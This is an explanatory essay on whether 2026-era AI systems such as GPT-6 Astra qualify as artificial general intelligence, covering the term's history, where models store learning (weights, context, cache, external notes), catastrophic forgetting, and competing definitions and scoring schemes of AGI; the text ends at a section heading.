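# Are Current AI Systems Artificial General Intelligence? Continual Learning, In-Context Adaptation and the Comparison with Human Memory

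## What is meant by AGI, and where can an AI system store what it learns?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote that AGI had arrived, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. Others hold that a system that does not learn from its own work cannot qualify, whatever else it can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had taken this view in February. NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* (2026) lists the lack of such learning first among the gaps he named.

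### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

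The term spread after it was coined a second time. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and needed a better title than "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that a former employee, Shane Legg, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and that someone pointed out Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. Goertzel did not love the phrase, but the obvious alternative, "strong AI", had two problems. Its opposite was "weak AI", a needlessly rude name for a system like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

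In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs that do one specialised thing, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. The contrast is about the range of tasks a system can do, which is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

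Early descriptions of AGI included learning. Pennachin and Goertzel list five abilities that an AGI should have, two of which are learning from its surroundings and teachers, and getting better at new types of problem with experience. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, goes further and argues that the mark of general intelligence is the ability to acquire and improve knowledge and skills, and that having a large stock of them is not enough. So people who say a system that has stopped learning is not AGI are applying a requirement older than current language models.

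Its age does not make it right, though. Voss was building a prototype that learned continuously, so he had a reason to define the goal that way. Pennachin and Goertzel admit that their list draws on human intelligence and may be "a little too anthropomorphic". Gubrud's definition requires that a system be able to acquire general knowledge but does not specify when, so it is debatable whether a system that acquired all its knowledge before release qualifies.

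### What training changes and what use leaves alone

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units carries a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. Training software then shows the network a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software looks up the token that really came next and computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. If the network gave the right token a 2% chance, the loss is 3.9; at 50% it is 0.7. For each weight *w* the software works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss *L*, and moves the weight a small step in that direction:

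*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the size of the step. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, and whatever the model learns about grammar, geography or bookkeeping is spread across the weights. Further rounds of training, some based on people's ratings of the model's answers, adjust the weights again.

After training, the developers stop changing the weights. Hassabis, quoted by Asianet Newsable, describes today's systems as "kind of frozen and then put out into the world". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) points out that a user who praises a good answer does not change the weights. The developers may later train a new version, but each version's weights stay fixed while it is in use.

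To answer a question, the model works from its context: the question, any standing instructions, the conversation so far, documents the user has attached, and results from tools such as a web search. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. Each step uses the model's weights without changing them. The maximum size of the context is called the context window. Transformer reports that several companies had reached context windows of one to two million tokens by early 2026, and estimates that two million tokens is about 25 novels.

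While the model processes the context, it also produces intermediate results, which the software stores in the key-value cache. At each layer of the network, every token gets two lists of numbers: a key, which roughly describes what the token can be matched on, and a value, which holds the information the token passes along when a match occurs. To produce the next token, the model forms a third list, a query, compares it with all the keys, and blends the values in proportion to how well their keys match. Since the weights and the earlier text do not change, the keys and values for that text do not change either, so the software keeps them instead of recomputing them for every new token. The cache therefore holds a processed form of the context, which the model can rebuild from the same text if the software deletes it.

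A third place an AI system can store what it learns is external memory, which is outside the model. It consists of notes, files or a database that the harness, the software around the model, can write to and later copy from into the context. This is normally how a chatbot recalls details from a user's conversation last month. Transformer compares external memory to the clues that the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, tattoos on his body.

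### One fact, three places to put it

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that a supplier, Brandt, now writes the day first in its invoice dates, so 03/04, which used to mean 4 March, now means 3 April.

If the fact was only in the context, the assistant reads Brandt's dates correctly for as long as that conversation continues. On Tuesday the user opens a new conversation and uploads an invoice. The context now contains only Tuesday's instructions and invoice, so the assistant takes 03/04 as 4 March, as it would have the week before. A provider may save Monday's key-value cache to reduce computation if the same text comes in again, but Tuesday's conversation begins with different text, so the cache can't be reused. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), classifies such caches as external memory. If the user had gone back to Monday's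 conversation, the sentence about Brandt would still be there, until the conversation outgrew the window and the harness cut or summarised its older parts.

With external memory, the harness saves the line "Brandt invoices: day first" on Monday. On Tuesday it searches its notes for the supplier's name and adds that line to the new context, and the assistant gets the date right with no change to its weights. This works only if a person or the model chose to save the fact, the note contains the useful detail rather than just "Brandt changed its format", and the search finds the note. The search may miss it if Tuesday's invoice comes from a Brandt subsidiary with another name. One advantage is that the user can open the file, read the line and delete it if Brandt changes back.

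If the user's company instead trains the weights overnight on a few hundred Brandt invoices labelled with the correct dates, the assistant can get Tuesday's date right without a note or a search. But the company needs hundreds of examples to teach what the user had explained in one sentence, and nobody can find the line about Brandt in the weights. The training may also make the assistant read other suppliers' dates day first.

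Hou and colleagues describe the same three places as layers, with the weights innermost and the context outermost. They say that the outer layers are easier to write to and inspect, but have less stable recall and less capacity. The claim about capacity is doubtful for external memory, since a cheap disk can hold more text than any model could memorise. The limit there is how much text a search can usefully bring into the context at one time.

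### Catastrophic forgetting

The spill-over onto other suppliers' dates is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. It happens because many facts share the same weights. A network with only two weights can show this. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights equal to 1, so that the input (1, 1) gives 2, the right answer for an old fact. The network is then trained on a new fact, that the input (1, 0) should give 3. The second weight doesn't affect that answer, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new fact right, but the old input gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have got both facts right, and training on both together would have found them. The network lost the old fact because nothing in the new training data penalised the loss. Hou and colleagues describe the full-scale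 problem in the same terms, as keeping total error low over every task so far when the data from earlier tasks are missing or only partly available. Researchers first saw the effect in small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer calls it no less inevitable in modern language models, but reports that developers can limit the damage by mixing old material in with the new.

### What people mean by continual learning

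In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep learning from new data and experience over time without forgetting what it learned before. This definition does not specify what the system should learn. Hou and colleagues write that a general intelligence must update its knowledge, accumulate skills and adjust its behaviour to feedback, but a system can do one of these without the others.

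The Brandt case is an example of remembering a new fact. A written note works well here because a single sentence can state the whole fact.

Acquiring a skill means becoming able to do something new, such as matching invoices against delivery records in an unfamiliar accounting system. Some skills can also be stored outside the weights. Hou and colleagues describe Voyager, a language-model agent that writes code as it explores its environment, saves the reusable pieces and calls on them in later tasks. This works for skills that can be written out as procedures, but it is harder to see what an agent would save for a skill such as recognizing a foreign accent.

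Getting better at a job through experience is another kind of learning. After three months, a good accounts clerk makes fewer mistakes than in the first week, knows which discrepancies are worth a phone call, and handles a supplier new to the office better than a new clerk would. Nobody told the clerk most of this, and the clerk might struggle to write it down. Notes work least well for this kind of learning. Hou and colleagues warn that a summary that omits the reason for a hard-won improvement can silently undo it.

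Much of the disagreement over whether AI systems "learn" arises because people have different items on this list in mind. In *Continual Learning*, the machine-learning researcher Christian Henning (2025) argues that a continual learner must also learn from what it stores. Henning grants that memory and learning both involve retaining the past, and cites the Neural Turing Machine and the Differentiable Neural Computer, two research designs in which a network learns to read from and write to a separate memory. If a system already had every skill it needed, mastering such a memory would be real progress on storage. A home robot, for example, could look up which plants it watered last week. But Henning argues that this would still not be continual learning, which requires the system to refine its internal representations, generalise across tasks and adapt as the world changes. On this view, retrieval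 and long contexts are workarounds that can create an illusion of memory.

The distinction between storing and learning is a good one, since a filing cabinet gets no better at bookkeeping as it fills with invoices. But Henning's description of learning combines generalisation and adaptation with changes to internal representations, and the first two can happen without the third. An assistant might review fifty saved corrections, notice that suppliers from one region always put the day first in dates, and write that rule into its notes. It would then do better with a supplier it had never met, though its internal representations would not have changed. Hou and colleagues would count this as continual learning because they consider improvement in the whole system, including the harness, while Henning's wording seems to exclude it. They disagree about whether the improvement has to take place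 inside the network, and the distinction between storage and learning does not settle that.

### What "real time" adds

Definitions of AGI that require learning often also require it to be continual. Voss contrasted systems that sense, act and learn on an ongoing basis with those that do all their learning "in batch mode" and then cannot easily adapt without retraining. Hassabis has since made much the same distinction. According to a summary of a podcast interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* (2025), current models lack people's ability to learn in every new moment and instead learn every few months, when a new training run happens.

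An AI system must retain what it learns as well as learn it quickly. For Hou and colleagues, what happens during use counts as continual learning only if it persists. A model that tries twenty solutions and keeps the best one has improved its answer to that question, but the model is unchanged afterwards. Information can be added to the context quickly but does not last there, while a new model version retains what it has learned but arrives months later. A saved note is both quick and durable, but only works for information that fits in a note. Researchers are also working on test-time training, which changes some of the network's weights while it processes a text, though in some versions the change is used only for that text.

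How quickly a system needs to learn depends on the work. Retraining every night would fall far short of the standard of "every new moment", but it would have been in time for Tuesday's invoice. It would be too slow for a clerk who hears about the new date format while on the phone to Brandt and has to apply it thirty seconds later.

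## Do current systems meet the main definitions of AGI?

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang both announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026 without defining it. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

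Huang's post followed three days later and credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, as Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) adds that Huang promised 400,000 more processors. Huang had already declared in March that AGI had been achieved, and that time he did explain what he meant: an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. R&D World quotes him conceding that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero.

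A week after Astra's launch, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, compared the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since 1950. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) has no Astra results for some of these tests. It relies on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a system passes by creating something its designers cannot explain. The society also notes that no test for AGI is generally accepted, so the September claims can only be checked against one definition at a time.

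### OpenAI's charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not mention learning, so a system released with all the knowledge it needed could meet it, as long as most jobs do not require the worker to learn.

In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper on measuring progress towards AGI, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) like that OpenAI's charter focuses on what a system can do rather than how it does it. But they object to its use of economic value, because some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and the value a system creates can't be measured until it is in use. They also think the charter sets a high standard, roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

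In early 2026 Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, judged that AI clearly did not meet this definition, which would require employers to prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. Astra is stronger than the models Todd discussed, but its results are uneven. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Benchmark writers tend to pick tasks that are hard for models, and the society gives no human scores for these tests, so a low score does not prove that people would do better. But these results also don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. If the charter's phrase includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, a language model is far from meeting the definition.

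### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues use a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis is generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks a system can do. The other is performance, which has five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
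| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, so they judge a model's English prose only against that of literate, fluent adults. To earn a level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and placed no system at any higher general level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the same models already were AGI because they could do so many kinds of things. Morris and colleagues agreed about the breadth but replied that a model that is not reliably correct at code or mathematics does not perform well enough. They consider Competent AGI the best match for what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

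This definition requires learning. A general system's tasks must include "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", and Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. They do not say how long a new skill must last. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that involves working out the rules of unfamiliar environments, so it learns new skills within a session. Whether it would still have them a month later depends on what its harness saves.

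Todd concluded that the models of early 2026 had not reached the Competent level. They were expert at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost all people at running a project for more than a couple of days, navigating websites, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and learning from experience that no longer fitted in their context. Some of this has since changed. In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. But a vendor's video is weak evidence of reliability, and this one does not test learning over weeks. Astra may well match the median skilled adult on tasks that fit within a session. It would then count as Competent AGI if the requirement is performance on "most cognitive tasks", but perhaps not if lasting learning is also required.

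Google DeepMind has since proposed a more exact method. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten cognitive faculties, including learning and memory, and would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a lower bar than comparison with skilled adults, but the system has to do well on all ten faculties, not just on most tasks. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and score only its results, so an assistant that remembers by consulting its notes could get full credit. They acknowledge that this resembles concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also found large gaps in the available tests of learning. Their paper profiles three hypothetical systems and does not rate any real one.

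### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from over a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows:

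| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new information. Sample tasks include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and laying out a balance sheet to match a standard the user explained earlier in the week. A system that can't do such things can score at most 90, so this definition requires lasting learning. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with 90 points overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing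 the whole profile of scores.

But memory storage accounts for only ten of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. Full points for memory storage would have raised its score to 67. The other 33 lost points were seven for speed, six each for working memory, retrieval and vision, four for hearing, three for reasoning and one for general knowledge. The six lost for retrieval include all four of the points available for not making things up.

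These scores are old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 with a good harness to score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks on every ability. A score for Astra would depend on who marked it, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat long contexts and search tools as workarounds for missing memory, while Burnell and colleagues would give credit for whatever the whole system can do.

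### How to average the scores

Adding up the ten scores lets a strength make up for a weakness. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero for memory storage, even though skill in mathematics does not help with remembering. A geometric mean penalizes low scores more. It is the tenth root of the product of the ten percentages, so it is zero if any ability scores zero.

If GPT-5 had earned half marks for memory storage and its other scores had stayed the same, its ordinary mean would have risen from 57 to 62 and its geometric mean from 0 to about 57. With full marks, the two would be 67 and about 61. However, the geometric mean is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. One point out of ten for memory storage would raise it from 0 to about 49, while the next nine would add only about 12. This seems to overstate the progress of a system that would still remember only a tenth of what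 it should.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid both problems by averaging over a whole family of means. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean with exponent *p* is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises weak abilities even more. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The calculation for GPT-5 starts from a slightly earlier total of 58. The mean falls to 50 at *p* = 0.5, to 16 at *p* = 0, and to 0 at *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1.

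The geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. With a trillionth, the mean would be about 4. The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's hearing score drops from about 60% to about 1%, because the model got full marks for recognising speech but zero on other skills, including rhythm and music. Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is poor support for the 24% figure, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

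Fourati is right that a total can hide a serious weakness, but the choice of average doesn't affect whether a system is AGI under this definition, because each of these averages reaches 100 only when all ten abilities score 100. The choice does affect how close a system appears to be, so "57% of the way to AGI" means little unless the reader knows which average was used.

### The case that AGI is already here

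In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which four academics at the University of California San Diego argue that current language models are AGI (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). Their fields are philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they argue that general intelligence needs breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

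Chen and colleagues then reject several requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it does not require perfection, even within a speciality, or the ability to do every cognitive task, because no person meets either standard. It also need not work like a human brain or exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. Nor does it require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthesised speech. They compare language models' tendency to make things up with people's false memories. They also think industry leaders demand too much of AI, including instant learning. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

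They propose three levels of evidence, which they compare to the way people judge one another. At the Turing-test level, a system shows basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level calls for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best models had already reached the first two levels.

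Comparing AI systems with individual people helps identify definitions that no person could meet. The comparison is less useful when it combines exemptions drawn from different people. Hawking shows that someone can be intelligent without moving, and a person with false memories shows that someone can be intelligent without being accurate. But Hawking could still learn a new theory and use it the following year. People can lack any one ability and still be intelligent, but it does not follow that a system can lack several at once and still be intelligent.

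Their third level looks different after recent results in mathematics. In September 2026, within days of the statements by Brockman and Huang, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. OpenAI then used Astra to write the proof in a form that a computer can check, and to verify it. Axios reports that Astra had also helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers.

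In mathematics, AI has arguably reached the third level, since very few mathematicians ever solve a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes. It could be argued that a revolutionary breakthrough must change how a field thinks, not just answer a question people had already posed. Even so, this proof makes it hard to maintain that language models only recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems, an objection that Chen and colleagues discuss.

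The proof still does little to settle whether current models are AGI. Chen and colleagues did not require the third level, so their argument did not need the proof. It is evidence of depth in one field, while most of their critics doubt the models' breadth or reliability. The proof also came from a model more capable than Astra, and the AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

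### Eight tasks out of ten

According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that the claim had "no evidence and no definitions" behind it. Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up at the end of 2024 for a bet about AI's abilities at the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

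The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into symbolic form. The video game requires learning, but only while the game lasts. None of the ten tasks requires a system to get better at a job over months, so a frozen model could in principle pass them all.

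When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. A Physics Forums user reposted his remarks in *On Progress Toward AGI*. Marcus was a party to the bet, so he was not a neutral judge, and he wrote this before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Astra's help in checking that proof is relevant to the task about converting proofs. But checking one proof doesn't complete the task, which calls for arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature.

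Forrester, a consultancy that thinks AGI has arrived, reasonably objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. Three of the ten are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system must pass eight tasks, so it has to succeed at one or more of these three, which hardly any human could do. Passing the test is therefore too strict as a necessary condition for AGI, but it works as a sufficient one, since a system that passed would be very hard to call narrow.

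Forrester also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then switched to the ten tasks. The switch would matter if a model scored 100 under the earlier definition and Marcus still refused to call it AGI. No model has a published score near 100, so for now no model qualifies as AGI by either standard.

### A vague boundary

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has observed that a vague boundary causes more dispute the closer one gets to it. GPT-4, which scored 27 points out of 100, fell short whether AGI meant matching the median skilled adult or the top 1%, and whether or not a system had to remember the previous week. For Astra, the answer can depend on these choices. Chen and colleagues would call it AGI, but it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, and it may or may not reach Google DeepMind's Competent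 level.

Two of DeepMind's co-founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, have treated AGI as still to come. Todd quotes Hassabis as saying in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Hassabis has described it as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that people can. A system with one lasting weakness would not meet that standard, however good it is at mathematics. Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, co-wrote both DeepMind papers, and the one from March 2026 still describes AGI as a future milestone.

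ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra and called it meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

### Is good performance enough?

Other critics think that models could pass all of these tests without being intelligent. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that language models are getting better at statistically approximating intelligent behaviour, but that this is different from intelligence. Companies train models on material that resembles the benchmarks, so a high score may not carry over to real work.

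They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody took this as proof that pigeons reason abstractly. For language models, they cite a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same rating. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when they were told that the matter was uncertain.

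The news study shows a real problem with behaviour, which a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would have caught. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also appeal to Legg and Marcus Hutter's older definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition concerns only what the agent achieves, so they cannot easily use it against people who judge AI by its behaviour. Their argument is stronger as a warning that if a model gets its answers by an unfamiliar process, people have less reason to expect it to cope in untested situations.

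Some of their other evidence is now less convincing. They play down AI's mathematical results on the grounds that some of Paul Erdős's problems remained open because they were obscure, not because they were deep, but this does not apply to Navier–Stokes. Their economic evidence, such as an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, predates the models of 2026. Their claim that models depend heavily on people to set tasks and correct mistakes is harder to dismiss, and mathematical proofs do not test it.

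Yann LeCun and three co-authors object to the goal of AGI itself in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that human intelligence is not general, since people are good at what evolution needed them to do and cannot see which abilities they lack. In their example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program can beat him. They conclude that a definition of AGI that uses human ability as its standard of generality contradicts itself, and that a definition requiring every possible task could not be met by any system with limited resources.

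Hassabis and Elon Musk answered that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both points can be true, because "general" is a matter of degree. Researchers adopted the word to contrast with programs that did one specialised thing, and a person who can learn chess, plumbing and medicine is general in that sense even if machines are better at chess.

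Goldfeder and colleagues instead want the field to aim for AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and to measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks and how wide a range it can learn. A model would get no credit for skills it already has. GPT-5's ten points for mathematics would therefore count for much less than they do in Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring, and its zero for storing new information would count for much more.

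## Must a general intelligence keep learning after its training ends?

Goldfeder and colleagues' emphasis on learning is also the basis of a common argument that a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed while people use it, cannot be AGI:

1. General intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills, not a stock of skills already acquired.
2. The world keeps changing, so a fixed stock of skills sooner or later fails.
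3. A frozen model has a fixed stock of skills.
4. Therefore a frozen model may be very skilled, but it is not a general intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the definition of intelligence and the claim about frozen models. The premise about change gives people who doubt the definition a practical reason to care about learning.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The definition comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, the forerunners of ARC-AGI-3. Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy as much of it as they like, by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system unlimited practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

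*generalisation difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*)

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training showed. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needed 0.2 units of experience, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2), which is 2. If the second needed 0.8, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. The first is therefore three times as intelligent by this measure, although both are equally skilled at the task.

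Chollet calls a trained network in use a "skill program" and counts the training algorithm that produced it as part of the intelligent system. His definition of intelligence fits the argument against frozen models well, but he does not present it as the only correct one, and he treats generality as a matter of degree. Anyone who uses his definition to rule out frozen models has to show that it captures what people mean by general intelligence.

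Efficient learning is probably only part of what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Most people in their seventies learn new software more slowly than they did at twenty, but we don't usually conclude that a judge of that age has lost most of her general intelligence.

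A stock of ready answers isn't enough for intelligence either. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report by the philosophy news site Daily Nous on the *Nature* piece by Chen and colleagues. A large enough lookup table, with a stored reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent at all. The table can't learn, but it also never works anything out, and that may be why it isn't intelligent. A person who solves an unfamiliar puzzle tonight and has forgotten it by morning has still used intelligence to solve it.

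A more defensible premise is that a general intelligence must be able to cope with new problems. *Real AGI*, a post that proposes a stricter definition of the term, tries to derive a need for continuous learning from this premise. It argues that people can think about any topic with some success, and that thinking about a topic that was not in the training data requires learning about it. That seems right, but the learning only has to last as long as the thinking does. A model's context may be enough for a topic that takes an afternoon, but probably not for one that takes a year of reading and experiment.

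### When the world changes

A system whose skills are fixed after training can lose to an opponent who keeps learning. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of the strategy video game StarCraft II, after imitating roughly 18 years' worth of human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years, according to *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. If a professional played it five times in one afternoon, she would have little time to work out its habits, and it might well win. Over a hundred games in a month, she could study its weaknesses and exploit them, while AlphaStar would go on playing as it did on the first day. When people say that a professional can play StarCraft, they assume she could also cope with a strategy nobody had tried before. On this view, AlphaStar never had the skill in the ordinary sense, and the same is true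 of any system that stops learning after training and does a job where conditions change.

If a system could not adapt to a change, it lacks the ability to adapt now, even if the change is years away. That ability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which is fragile before anyone drops it. This is a response to the possible objection that a system can fail later and still have been intelligent earlier, just as a doctor who stopped reading journals in 2010 was still a good doctor in 2010.

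AlphaStar is a poor guide to whether a language model could adapt, though, because nobody could tell AlphaStar that its opponents had started attacking early. A language model can read a report on last month's matches, or a new tax rule, and act on it the same day. It struggles with changes that nobody has written down, or that would take more text to explain than its context can hold.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard what they call real-world flexibility as historically central to the idea of AGI. The Navier–Stokes proof is weak evidence of this flexibility because a mathematical problem does not change while someone is working on it.

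### Fixed weights, new skills

The claim that a frozen model has a fixed stock of skills is the weakest part of the argument. Astra already works out many of the rules of the unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3. The AGI Society reports that its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, without retraining, when an adapter preserved the model's reasoning state from one request to the next.

*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from one example, and can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. Whether this counts as learning is disputed. If it does, a frozen model can acquire skills but can't keep them.

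One could repair the argument by requiring a general intelligence to keep the skills it acquires, but Chollet's definition doesn't support this requirement. His ratio measures how little a system needs to acquire a skill, and it has no term for how long the skill lasts. Anyone who adds this requirement needs another reason to think that lasting learning is essential.

### The chess master's ten years

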